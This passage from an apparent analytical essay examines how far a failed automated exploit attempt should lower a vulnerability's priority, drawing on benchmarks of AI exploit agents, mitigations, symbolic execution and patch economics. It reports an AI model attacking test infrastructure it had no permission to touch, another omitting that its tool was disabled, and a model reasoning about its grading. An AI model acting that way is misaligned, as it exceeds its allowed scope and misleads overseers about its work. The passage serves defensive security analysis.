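F5 may also have misclassified the flaw. NCSC Ireland's advisory *F5 BIG-IP Vulnerability Reclassified as RCE, Under Exploitation* (2026) lists it as a failure to limit the use of resources, while F5's updated record calls it a stack-based buffer overflow. If the Irish advisory repeats F5's first classification, that would help explain the October verdict. A program that runs out of resources usually just stops, whereas engineers who see a stack overflow ask whether an attacker can execute code. An automated exploiter given the wrong classification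 could make the same mistake, as AXE did when the label "path traversal" led it to consider only reading files.

The October patch also prevents code execution, so customers who installed it promptly were protected from later attacks. But NCSC Ireland warns that attackers may have been using the flaw before F5 disclosed it. In that case, they already had an exploit when customers read that the flaw caused a crash.

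### Why famous reversals give no error rate

These four cases don't show how often such verdicts are wrong. People remember them because someone overturned the verdict, while most flaws that engineers judge unexploitable get no further public attention. Many of those are harmless. Others may be exploitable, but either nobody re-examines them or the people who exploit them keep quiet.

Suppose that a share *e* of all "not exploitable" verdicts are wrong, and that each wrong verdict has a probability *r* of being exposed in public. The share of verdicts that people see overturned is then

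*e* × *r*.

If one verdict in 1,000 is publicly overturned, the share of verdicts that are wrong could be 0.2 per cent or 10 per cent, depending on whether half of all wrong verdicts come to light or only 1 per cent do. Nobody has measured how many wrong verdicts come to light.

The value of *r* also varies between products. Attackers and researchers have good reason to study Ivanti's appliance, Apache and BIG-IP, which all accept traffic from the internet, and glibc, which is part of most Linux systems. Few outsiders will study the patches for a company's internal reporting tool. The absence of known mistakes in such a tool is therefore weak evidence that its makers judge flaws well, and Ivanti's mistake is weak evidence that its engineers judge flaws worse than others do.

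### Re-examining a thousand kernel bugs

Estimating an error rate requires re-examining a large group of verdicts, including those nobody has questioned. Zou, Li and colleagues (2021) did this in *SyzScope* for Linux kernel bugs reported by syzbot. They chose more than a thousand bugs whose visible effects seemed low-risk and built a system to search for worse effects of the same bugs.

The system found high-risk effects in 183 of the more than a thousand bugs, or over 15 per cent. Some let an attacker write anywhere in memory or control which code the kernel runs next. Some of the 183 still had no patch. Zou and colleagues note that developers may take longer to fix a bug and pass the fix on to users when they do not understand its effect on security.

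This is an error rate for first impressions. Like the V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 exploited, the bugs seemed low-risk because of what happened when the fuzzer triggered them. People may never have tried to exploit them. A failed attempt by a capable exploiter should be better evidence than a first impression, so its error rate could be lower.

The figure also differs from the share of exploitable bugs, because a primitive such as an arbitrary write to memory is not yet an exploit. But the system may have missed high-risk effects in some of the remaining bugs. If two-thirds of the bugs with known high-risk effects led to exploits, at least 10 per cent of the seemingly low-risk bugs would be exploitable. If a team used 10 per cent as its prior, instead of assuming that low-risk bugs are harmless and not testing them, a failed attempt by a tool with 50 per cent sensitivity would lower the probability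 to 5.3 per cent.

### The same Firefox bugs, a newer model

A vulnerability judged not exploitable because a model failed to exploit it may prove exploitable when a better model appears. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the Firefox browser. It sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, including 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*).

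Ben Asher and colleagues then asked the same model to exploit the bugs it had found. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target machine. The model succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only because the test version of Firefox lacked some of the browser's usual defences, including its sandbox.

Ben Asher and colleagues concluded from these failures that the model was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, and they predicted that this gap was unlikely to last long. If they had treated each failure as proof that a bug was unexploitable, they would have dismissed nearly all of these bugs. When Anthropic repeated the test on the Firefox 147 bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, the newer model produced 181 working exploits.

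The total of 181 counts successful attempts, not bugs. Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports, so the model must have exploited some bugs more than once, and a few easy bugs could account for most of the successes. The result therefore shows a large rise in the success rate per attempt, but not how many of the bugs that Opus 4.6 had failed to exploit were exploitable. Some of the 112 reports turned out to be unrelated to security, and for those a failure was the correct result.

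### ExploitBench, from spring to autumn 2026

ExploitBench gives a clearer picture because it uses a fixed set of flaws and reports how many were exploited. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built it from 41 patched flaws in V8. The agent receives the vulnerable version of the engine and also the patch, which ExploitGym withholds by default. A program checks each of the 16 capabilities. For the more advanced ones, it reruns the exploit with several different memory layouts, so an agent can't pass by copying an address that happened to work once.

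In the tests that Cheng and colleagues describe, each model made three ordinary attempts at each flaw and three more in which the harness prompted it to continue if it stopped too early. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns. The table shows how the results changed over the following months.

| Reported | Model | Result on the 41 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | All other models on the standard harness | Code execution on 0 |
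| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Code execution on 21 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Score of 70% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Score of 78.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Score of 100% |

In May, a team using any of the other models on the standard harness would have seen no code execution in 246 attempts. At least 126 of those attempts were on flaws that Claude Mythos Preview did exploit. By the formula for zero successes, six failures on one flaw rule out only that the model succeeds on that flaw more than 39 per cent of the time.

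The September scores come from OpenAI, which does not define them. They can't be simple counts of exploited flaws, because 78.5 per cent of 41 is not a whole number. They are probably averages, either over several attempts or over the 16 capabilities. With either kind of average, GPT-6 Astra must have executed code with all 41 flaws to get a perfect score. Claude Mythos Preview had therefore missed 20 exploitable flaws in May, which gives it a sensitivity of 51 per cent over all its attempts. At that sensitivity, its failure to exploit a flaw would have lowered a 30 per cent prior probability of exploitability to 17.3 per cent.

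Public exploits exist for some of the 41 flaws, so OpenAI's concern about prior exposure to old vulnerabilities applies here. But prior exposure does not make the old verdicts any more correct, because an exploit works whether the model invented it or remembered it, and a human attacker can also look up a public exploit.

At least one of the exploits in May does not appear to have come from memory. The public exploits for a 2023 V8 flaw worked only some of the time, while Claude Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. According to Seunghyun Lee, no public information about its technique existed. Lee had once discussed the same plan privately with the developer of an earlier exploit. They already knew the flaw was exploitable, but they quickly dismissed this plan as too complex.

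In OpenAI's test with recent V8 flaws, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities. Evans needed a second bug to exploit the glibc flaw and found it by studying pkexec by hand. If agents can find such bugs during an attempt, a flaw that can't be exploited on its own may soon become exploitable.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Prior exposure is much less of a concern in this test because the exploits became public only after every model's training data ended. All 12 contracts had been exploited in reality, so every failure meant that a model had missed an exploitable vulnerability. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12. The other models each made eight attempts to exploit one of the contracts, makina, and all of them failed.

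## When does a failure come with a good reason to think no exploit exists?

When an automated exploiter fails, its log may contain only unsuccessful attempts. It may also show an obstacle, such as a sandbox that stopped the attack or a length that no input can make large enough to overflow the buffer. An obstacle is better evidence than failed attempts alone because it also blocks attacks the tool never tried, and an engineer can check it without repeating the run.

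Its value depends on how many attacks it blocks. Suppose engineers establish that a certain set of routes to an exploit cannot work, and let *c* be the chance that at least one of those routes does work when a flaw of this kind is exploitable. The probability that the finding is exploitable then falls from *p* to

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*),

which is the formula for a failed attempt with *c* in place of the tool's sensitivity. If *c* is 80 per cent, a 30 per cent prior falls to 7.9 per cent. A complete proof covers every route, so *c* is 1 and the probability falls to zero. But engineers also make mistakes. If there is a 10 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and therefore worthless, the two results become 10.1 and 3 per cent.

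### A mitigation blocked the attempt

The weakest kind of obstacle is a mitigation, because it leaves the flaw in place. Wang and colleagues can switch several mitigations on and off in ExploitGym. For ordinary programs, these are ASLR and stack canaries. For the V8 JavaScript engine, the mitigation is a sandbox that replaces memory addresses inside JavaScript objects with entries in a table, so an attacker who corrupts an object can't make it point to arbitrary memory. For the Linux kernel, the mitigations are address randomisation and a block on unprivileged programs using user namespaces, which are private environments where a program has some administrator powers and can reach more of the kernel's code.

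After the main experiments, Wang and colleagues reran every task a model had solved, this time with mitigations on. The table shows each model's successes before and after.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Kernel | Total | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 5.6% |
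| The other four models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The mitigations probably did not cause all of these losses, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed. In Pu and colleagues' kernel experiment, the second run triggered only 45 of the 56 flaws (80 per cent) that the first had triggered. If exploits repeat at the same rate, Claude Mythos Preview would have lost about 31 of its 157 successes in a second run with the mitigations still off. Wang and colleagues do not report such a run.

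How many exploits survived also depended on the attacker. With the mitigations on, Claude Mythos Preview kept more than a quarter of its successes, GPT-5.4 kept about one in eighteen, and the four weakest models kept none. The comparison is not exact because the models had exploited partly different flaws. Still, if the mitigations had made most of these flaws unexploitable, a stronger attacker should have gained little. A failure against a sandbox therefore partly reflects the ability of the tool that attempted the exploit.

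Mitigations can also make a tool's failures much less informative. With mitigations off, at least 38 of the V8 flaws were exploitable and GPT-5.5 exploited 27, so its sensitivity was at most 71 per cent. With mitigations on, at least 17 were still exploitable but GPT-5.5 exploited only three, so its sensitivity was at most 18 per cent. (This assumes that any flaw it missed with mitigations off would also have been missed with them on.) A failure with mitigations off could lower a 30 per cent prior as far as 11.0 per cent, but a failure with them on could lower it only to 26.1 per cent. The prior should be lower with mitigations on, since they stop some attacks, but the failed run adds little further evidence.

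### What the defence depends on

Some mitigations make an attack improbable rather than impossible. Some agents in ExploitGym got past ASLR by changing only the predictable part of an address and guessing the few bits that varied. If four bits are unpredictable, a guess is right one time in 16. An attacker who gets only one guess will probably fail, but one who can make 50 has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding. The number of guesses depends on factors such as whether the service is configured to restart after a crash and whether anyone notices the crashes. An exploiter that stops after a few crashes may report that ASLR blocked it, although a patient attacker would get in.

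Other settings matter just as much. An administrator may allow user namespaces because other software needs them, which exposes parts of the kernel that the failed attempt could not reach. A team that relies on a mitigation should record which systems have it switched on and reopen the finding when that changes.

A mitigation may also stop an attacker only until they spend more time on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, without guidance from the experts supervising it. After 29 hours it had a working exploit, but the experts then found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the usual mitigations. They asked the model to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Someone who had tried the first exploit on the official release and seen it fail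 might have concluded that the mitigations were sufficient.

To find out how much mitigations contribute, a team can run the tool once with them on and once with them off. GPT-5.4's exploit for the V8 flaw that seemed to affect only debug builds worked with the defences off but failed with them on. Wang and colleagues explain that ASLR kept the model from reliably working out the addresses it needed, and that V8's sandbox and a second one around the browser's page-rendering process blocked the last steps. Together, the two results tell a team that the flaw gives an attacker real control and that its safety depends on those three defences. The failed run is therefore a good reason to check the defences, but it doesn't justify calling the flaw harmless.

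If the tool fails in both runs, the mitigations may not have caused the failure. The result is then evidence of the same kind as any other failed attempt, and its strength depends on the tool's sensitivity, even if the agent reports that the sandbox stopped it. If the tool fails with the mitigations off but succeeds with them on, the outcome probably depends heavily on chance, and the team should repeat both runs. The two versions of the program may also differ in other ways. For example, removing stack canaries means recompiling the program, which can change where it keeps its variables in memory.

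### Two flaws that look harmless apart

Attackers often use a second flaw to get around a mitigation. In a browser, an attacker may use one flaw to corrupt memory inside V8's sandbox and another to escape it. A team that tests the two separately might dismiss the first because the sandbox contains the damage, and the second because an attacker would already need control inside the sandbox. Each reason is correct for that flaw alone, but an attacker can combine the two. ExploitGym's V8 tasks include both kinds of flaw.

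An exploit may combine several vulnerabilities, but testing every combination quickly takes too long. A program with 50 open findings has 1,225 pairs, not counting chains of three or flaws that nobody has reported. It takes less work to record what partial control each finding gives an attacker and what an exploit would still need. If an attacker could exploit one finding by knowing memory addresses, and a later finding leaks them, the team should test the two together.

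The second flaw may also be unknown to the team. Suppose a program contains 20 undiscovered flaws, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of offering a way past a certain mitigation. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. The usual argument that an attacker "would need another bug" is therefore weak for large programs, especially if attackers can find such bugs easily. The browser exploit described in the system card chained together flaws that the model itself had found.

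An attacker can also use a second flaw instead of the first. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a 2023 flaw in the V8 engine, and the model failed to build a working exploit with it. The model then recalled a different V8 flaw, published in 2024, and used it to execute code. The failure is some evidence that the 2023 flaw was hard to exploit, but the engine was still open to attack.

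This also affects how to interpret GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends in code execution. At least one of Astra's attempts apparently succeeded through the wrong flaw, though another attempt at the same task may have succeeded through the right one. If none did, only 40 of the 41 flaws are known to be exploitable, and Claude Mythos Preview's sensitivity in May would be 52.5 per cent instead of 51. If Astra used other flaws in more of the tasks, Mythos Preview's sensitivity would be higher still.

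### A constraint with no solution

A stronger reason is that an exploit would need an input with contradictory properties. Suppose a program reads a number *n* between 0 and 255, rejects it if it is above 100, and then copies 2*n* + 8 bytes into a buffer that holds 256. To overflow the buffer, an attacker needs

*n* ≤ 100 and 2*n* + 8 > 256.

The second condition requires *n* to be at least 125, so no number satisfies both. An agent that tried every value from 0 to 100 would reach the same conclusion, but the constraint also explains why the overflow can't happen and shows that raising the limit to 150 would make it possible.

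Symbolic execution automates this kind of reasoning. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of actual inputs and records the condition at each branch. It then uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to check whether any input could follow that path and do damage. If the solver finds such an input, the team has a candidate exploit. If it shows that the conditions contradict each other, no input can do that damage along that path. The solver may also run out of time, and a harness should not record this as "no solution".

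The result holds only for the tool's model of the program, which may differ from the program that runs. In the example, the model treats *n* as a number from 0 to 255. If the compiled program stores it as a signed number, the input 200 becomes −56 and passes the check. The program then calculates a length of −104, which a copying function that takes unsigned lengths interprets as an enormous number. The buffer overflows even though the solver's answer was correct for the conditions it was given.

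The model may also leave out what happens between the check and the copy. Another part of the program running at the same time might change *n*, or an attacker might overwrite it through a different flaw. Tools often replace the operating system and large libraries with simplified descriptions, and an error in a description can hide an attack. Flaws that depend on timing, as many in the Linux kernel do, are particularly easy to miss this way.

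A gap in the model can hide a serious flaw, as it did with a login program called telnetd. The program accepted a user name from the network and passed it unchecked to another program, which let an attacker skip the password check. According to Shakevsky and colleagues, the flaw gave strangers full control of more than 212,000 devices on the internet. Two leading code analysis tools, CodeQL and Joern, do not find it by default. They follow data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm, but they have no description of the unusual memory function that telnetd uses to move the user name, so in their model the attacker's data never reaches the dangerous operation. These tools don't use symbolic execution, but an incomplete model can cause the same error in a solver.

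Antiproof, the system Shakevsky and colleagues built, avoids this mistake by assuming too many connections rather than too few. It collects all the functions that an attacker's input might reach, *R*<sub>E</sub>, and all those from which the program might reach a dangerous operation, *R*<sub>S</sub>. It flags the operation for testing if the two sets overlap. Because of the extra connections, an overlap may be a false alarm, but the absence of one is good evidence that attackers can't reach the operation. It would be much weaker evidence if it came from a tool that may have missed connections. Antiproof can still miss an unfamiliar connection, because its rules are heuristics tuned on known vulnerabilities.

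Large programs have too many paths for symbolic execution to examine them all. Thirty successive yes-or-no decisions can produce more than a billion paths, and a loop can add more each time it repeats. Tools therefore skip some paths or stop following a loop after a fixed number of repetitions. Finding a contradiction on every examined path does not rule out an exploit on the others. The analysis is then another failed attempt to find an exploit, though it covers far more inputs than an agent could try.

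The solver can also correctly rule out one kind of attack when another would work. If an address is four bytes long, the eleven characters available to attackers in Ivanti's appliance allow 11<sup>4</sup>, or 14,641, return addresses, few enough for a computer to check individually. None of them was usable, but this ruled out only attacks on the return address, and a different route worked.

### A server that is provably safe

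Dullien's paper on weird machines shows what is needed to prove that a flaw is unexploitable. A flaw can push a program into a "weird" state, one that the intended machine does not have. The proof must show that no sequence of inputs leads from any weird state the attacker can reach to a violation of the security property.

There can be a good reason to think no exploit exists for Dullien's example, a small server that returns a secret to anyone who supplies the matching password. If the passwords are random 32-bit numbers, the probability of finding a particular one in *n* guesses is *n*/2<sup>32</sup>, or about 0.02 per cent for a million guesses. For no exploit to exist, Dullien's attacker, who can flip a single bit of the server's memory, must not be able to do better than this.

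Dullien compares two versions of the server that behave identically when nobody interferes with them. One uses linked lists, in which each record contains the memory address of the next. An attacker who flips a bit in one of those addresses can make the server look for a record in the wrong place and mistake other values for a password or a secret. With the right preparation, this lets the attacker obtain a secret without guessing its password.

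The other version keeps each password and secret in a fixed row of slots and searches the row from beginning to end. It stores no addresses for the attacker to change. If it has 1,000 slots with two 32-bit numbers each, the attacker has 64,000 bits to choose from, but in outline there are only four cases:

- A bit in the attacker's own slot changes a value that the attacker already knew.
- A bit in an empty slot creates an entry that the attacker could have stored anyway.
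- A bit in a victim's password replaces one random number with another that is just as hard to guess.
- A bit in a victim's secret damages the secret, but the server still releases it only to someone with the password.

None of these improves the attacker's odds. A full proof also has to cover flips that happen during a server operation. Once it does, nobody needs to try the attacks, because the proof covers inputs that nobody has thought of and no tool has generated.

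The theorem still covers only the stated attacker and property. An attacker who can flip more bits, or change the program's code, might succeed. The fourth case also lets the attacker destroy a victim's secret. That could be serious in practice, but it does not violate a property that concerns only who learns the secret. A customer who hears that the server is "provably unexploitable" could easily expect more than the theorem guarantees.

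### Why such proofs are rare

A proof that no exploit exists must start from an exact definition of what attackers can do and what they must not achieve, and most software lacks one. Shakevsky and colleagues found none for the systems they tested, and had AI agents infer one from the documentation. Different agents could reasonably infer different definitions, and a proof based on one would not show that the software is secure under the others.

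The next difficulty is the number of weird states. Dullien's safe server has no addresses in its data and only one kind of record. Browsers and operating systems constantly create, move and delete enormous numbers of linked objects, much like the version of the server that Dullien could exploit. A typical memory flaw also lets an attacker flip more than one bit. Shakevsky and colleagues note that finding exploitable flaws is undecidable in general, which means no single method can give the right answer for every program. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, but someone has to find each one, and a change to the code or the compiler may invalidate it.

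Engineers can avoid the problem by proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, so that an attacker never reaches a weird state. They have done this for small systems such as seL4, an operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Linux. AI may reduce the work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and a model that can do that may also be able to prove facts about programs. People would still have to decide which attackers and harms the proof should cover.

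A team that already has a finding cannot prove that the flaw does not exist, and proving it unexploitable will usually take far more work than fixing it. Proofs are more useful for narrow claims that many findings depend on, such as that a length can never exceed a certain value or that one component cannot write to another's memory. One such proof may settle dozens of findings.

### When the model says "not exploitable"

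An agent often ends a failed run with its own verdict on the flaw. Some models reach this verdict too early, so a team needs to know how often it is right. Let *a* be the chance that the model says "not exploitable" about a flaw that nobody can exploit, and *b* the chance that it says so about an exploitable one. After such a verdict, the probability that the flaw is exploitable is

*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

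If the model recognises every unexploitable flaw, *a* is 1. Suppose the prior probability that a flaw is exploitable is 30 per cent, and *b* is the share of exploitable flaws that the model wrongly calls unexploitable. After the model calls a flaw unexploitable, the probability that it is exploitable falls to 4.1 per cent if *b* is 10 per cent, 17.6 per cent if *b* is 50 per cent and 27.8 per cent if *b* is 90 per cent. A model that calls every flaw unexploitable also has an *a* of 1, but its *b* is 1 too, so its verdict leaves the probability at 30 per cent.

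OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists a test called Impossible ExploitGym, on which the model scored 100 per cent. The announcement does not define the test or give a score for any other model, and the alignment section of the system card does not describe a test with this name. The name suggests that it tests whether a model can recognise when no exploit exists. However, OpenAI lists it among its alignment results, next to a test of whether the model attacks things outside its task, so it may instead measure how often the model stays within its limits when it cannot succeed. In that case, the score would show restraint but would not show whether the model's verdicts are correct.

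If the test measures how often the model recognises an impossible task, the score shows that *a* is close to 1 on those tasks. It leaves *b* unknown, because a test with only impossible tasks can't show how often the model gives up on possible ones. How OpenAI made the tasks impossible would also matter, because a model may easily notice that someone has patched the flaw, for instance, but struggle to recognise that a real flaw gives an attacker too little control to exploit it.

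The related test is better documented. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of which may have been impossible, and hid a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task in 1.3 per cent of runs, so at least some of these tasks were possible.

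OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra often considered how it would be graded during this test, mostly by questioning whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model that suspects this may conclude that no exploit exists because of how the task looks, rather than because it found something in the code that prevents one. A team should therefore ask the model to identify what prevents an exploit whenever it concludes that none exists.

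Nobody knows how many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. The blogger abstatisticalconsulting, in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent can be solved, since some real vulnerabilities may never allow code execution. According to the system card, OpenAI used 869 tasks, and a judge confirmed that each exploit used the intended flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4 per cent, or about 368 tasks. If the blogger's estimate is right, between 31 and 48 per cent of the tasks it failed were possible, and a team that took each failure as proof that the flaw was unexploitable would have been wrong that often.

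A model may also give a verdict without disclosing that the test was faulty. In another experiment, OpenAI gave models questions that normally require a web search but disabled the search tool. In 77.8 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's final answer did not mention that the tool was unavailable, compared with 1.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. An exploiter with a broken debugger might similarly report that a flaw is unexploitable without saying that it could not examine the program's memory. The harness should record tool failures instead of relying on the model to report them.

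A team can measure both rates on its own software by testing the model on a mixture of flaws with known exploits and flaws whose proposed attack the team has deliberately made impossible, for example by removing the only route to the vulnerable code. The two groups should not be distinguishable by their descriptions or version numbers. If the model labels 18 of 20 impossible cases and 6 of 20 possible ones "not exploitable", *a* is about 90 per cent and *b* about 30 per cent, and that verdict lowers a 30 per cent prior probability of exploitability to 12.5 per cent. With only 20 cases in each group, the true rates could differ considerably from these estimates.

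## How far should a failed attempt lower a finding's priority?

A failed attempt mainly changes the probability that a finding is exploitable. The finding's priority also depends on who is likely to attack, what they could damage and how much work or disruption the repair would involve. A finding with a 5 per cent chance of being exploitable may deserve a repair today if the fix takes an hour and the server holds customer data, while one with a 50 per cent chance may be able to wait if the repair would stop a factory and hardly anyone can reach the machine.

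### What waiting costs

Suppose a team can fix a finding now or at the next planned maintenance, three months away. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is exploitable and *a* the probability that, if it is, someone exploits it during those three months. Let *D* be the damage an attack would do and *C* the extra cost of fixing now instead of later. The team should fix the finding now if

*p* × *a* × *D* > *C*.

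Two hypothetical findings each have a 30 per cent prior probability of being exploitable. One is on a server that anyone on the internet can reach, and the fix is a quick update. The other is on an isolated server that controls a production line, and fixing it now would require stopping the line. A tool with 50 per cent sensitivity tries to exploit both and fails, so the probability that each is exploitable falls to 17.6 per cent.

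| | Exposed server | Isolated server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack in three months, if exploitable | 20% | 2% |
| Damage from an attack | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss from waiting, before the attempt | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Expected loss from waiting, after the failure | $17,600 | $7,100 |
| Extra cost of fixing now | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Before the failed attempt, the team should update both servers immediately. After it, waiting is cheaper for the isolated server, but the team should still update the exposed server now because the expected loss from waiting is almost nine times the cost of the update.

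The team can also work out in advance how sensitive a tool must be for its failure to justify waiting. Waiting becomes the cheaper choice once *p* falls below *t* = *C*/(*aD*), which is 2 per cent for the exposed server and 25 per cent for the isolated one. A single failure brings *p* below *t* if the tool's sensitivity is greater than

*s*\* = 1 − *t*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *t*)).

This gives 95.2 per cent for the exposed server and 22.2 per cent for the isolated one. AXE, the web application exploiter, had a measured sensitivity of 30 per cent, which would be enough for the isolated server. But its confidence interval starts at 18 per cent, so a cautious team would want a larger test before relying on the result.

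A failed attempt reduces a finding's expected loss by at most a fraction *s*, so at 50 per cent sensitivity it can at most halve the loss. If two findings cost the same to fix, a failure on one can then move it behind the other only if its expected loss was less than twice the other's. Estimates of damage and of the chance of attack are often wrong by more than a factor of two. In the example, isolation alone changes the chance of attack tenfold.

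### Scarce repairs and rare attacks

Teams have good reason to look for findings that can wait, because they can't keep up even with the most urgent ones, and time spent on a flaw that nobody can exploit delays repairs to flaws that attackers are already using. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide to new US government rules by the security company Tenable, cites figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of known exploited ones, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full repair was 43 days.

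Attackers also ignore most published flaws. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports attacks on only about 6 per cent of 237,687 entries in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known vulnerabilities. Fewer than 5 per cent of the exploited flaws affected more than a tenth of organisations.

Flaws found with AI don't seem to be an exception so far. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, July 2026) reported that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 per cent. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, combined a personal list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from a research group at Berkeley. Garrity counted a flaw as exploited if VulnCheck's catalogue contained confirmed evidence of real attacks on it.

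The 1.3 per cent and the overall rate Garrity compares it with, 1.4 per cent for the first half of 2026, measure different things. The overall rate is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's catalogue in those six months, whatever their age, divided by the number published in the same period. The AI figure is the share of one group of flaws exploited so far. Many of these are probably recent, since Garrity only began tracking the Anthropic disclosures in April, and attackers may not have got to them yet. In the full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 newly exploited flaws (30 per cent) had been public for more than a year before the earliest evidence of an attack. The final share for the AI-discovered flaws could therefore be well above 1.3 per cent.

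Multiplying the 6 per cent by *p* would count exploitability twice, because the 6 per cent is a share of all published flaws, including those that nobody can exploit. If 30 per cent of published flaws were exploitable and attackers exploited 6 per cent of them all, the chance of attack for an exploitable flaw would be 20 per cent.

The same applies to EPSS, which estimates the chance of an attack within 30 days. A team can instead reduce the score in proportion to the fall in *p*. If a failure lowers *p* from 30 to 17.6 per cent, an EPSS probability of 10 per cent becomes 5.9 per cent. This adjustment makes sense only while nobody is known to have an exploit.

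None of these rates covers flaws in a company's own software, which usually have no CVE entry. Fewer attackers will study such software, but any who do are less likely to be noticed.

### Attackers choose where to try again

An average rate of attack is a poor guide to the risk to a particular system because attackers choose their targets. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's data, and attackers continued to favour devices at the edge of company networks, such as those made by Cisco and F5. The few flaws that attackers use also do a great deal of harm. Czarniak (2026) writes in *Demystifying AI Exploits* that exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way into a network in the break-ins that the security company Mandiant investigated the previous year.

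A flaw can also be exploited even if most attackers fail. If 50 attackers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of building an exploit for it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent, and that attacker may share or sell the exploit. Small risks add up across findings too. A team that postpones 200 findings, each with a 5 per cent chance of being exploitable, should expect about ten of them to be exploitable, and an attacker may need only one.

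TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* argues that AI helps attackers mainly by making it cheap to keep trying. Its example is a flaw in the website software WordPress, which Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber found using four AI agents. Kues made the agents try different approaches and told them not to stop when their first attempts failed. The agents found a way to read the site's database, then needed several more hours to turn that into administrator access and code execution. A run that stopped during those hours would have left a failure in the log. TrustedSec points out that another operator could give the same model the same code and get nothing.

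But persistence helps only an attacker who can reach the flaw. TrustedSec stresses that a model can't reach a network segment it has no route to, and that a flaw behind a login or an unusual setting is worth less to an attacker. This supports treating the two servers in the example differently, since thousands of people can repeat the attempt on the exposed server with better tools, while an attacker has to break into something else before trying the isolated one.

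A failed attempt can also be weak evidence that attackers will struggle, even if the flaw is exploitable. Exploitable flaws that withstand a serious attempt tend to be harder to exploit, so an attacker with a similar tool is less likely to exploit them within three months. The table holds *a* fixed, so it slightly overstates the remaining risk from such attackers. For attackers with a much better tool, the team's failure provides little evidence about *a*.

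### When severity scores don't predict success

In *FORGE* (June 2026), Shaikh tested an automated exploiter on 603 published vulnerabilities and reports success on 409, or 67.8 per cent. The success rate hardly changed with the EPSS score, which suggests that the score doesn't show teams which failures to trust.

| EPSS probability of attack | Exploited |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 68.0% |
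| 1% to 10% | 67.7% |
| 10% or more | 62.5% |

The lower figure in the last row means little because that group had only 32 flaws. Success rates varied just as little across the CVSS severity bands.

Shaikh's definition of exploitation is broad. FORGE writes a small web application that uses the vulnerable package, and attacks that instead of the original product. The application includes features that make attacks easier to demonstrate, such as visible error messages and unrestricted code execution. An AI judge then places the result on one of four levels. A run counts towards the 68 per cent if an input at least activates the flaw, which can be closer to proving vulnerability than exploitability. The rate would be 54 per cent if only significant attacker-controlled effects counted, such as stolen data. For full compromise it would be 5.5 per cent, although the judge's rules exclude some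 kinds of flaw from that level. Shaikh also left out memory errors in C and C++ programs, which make up most of ExploitGym.

EPSS is still useful despite the flat rates, because it predicts what attackers will do, not what is possible. According to Cyentia, about half of the flaws with an EPSS probability of at least 10 per cent were exploited, and this group included 80 per cent of all exploited flaws. Many flaws are easy to trigger in a test application but of no interest to criminals. A valid attempt can therefore add information that the scores lack, but a failed one is no reason to disregard a high EPSS score.

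Of FORGE's 194 failures, 179 were not valid attempts because the system could not build or start its test application, so it never attacked anything. The other 15 came after a working application was running. Shaikh warns that even these may mean that the application never used the vulnerable code, and that they do not show the flaw is unexploitable in production.

The 603 flaws came from a collection that an earlier system, CVE-GENIE, had tried to reproduce in the original software. CVE-GENIE had failed on 287 of them, and FORGE triggered 182 of those (63 per cent). FORGE also failed on 89 of the 316 that CVE-GENIE had reproduced. A team that lowered a finding's priority whenever one of these systems failed would often have done so because of a build problem.

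### What existing policies do with a failure

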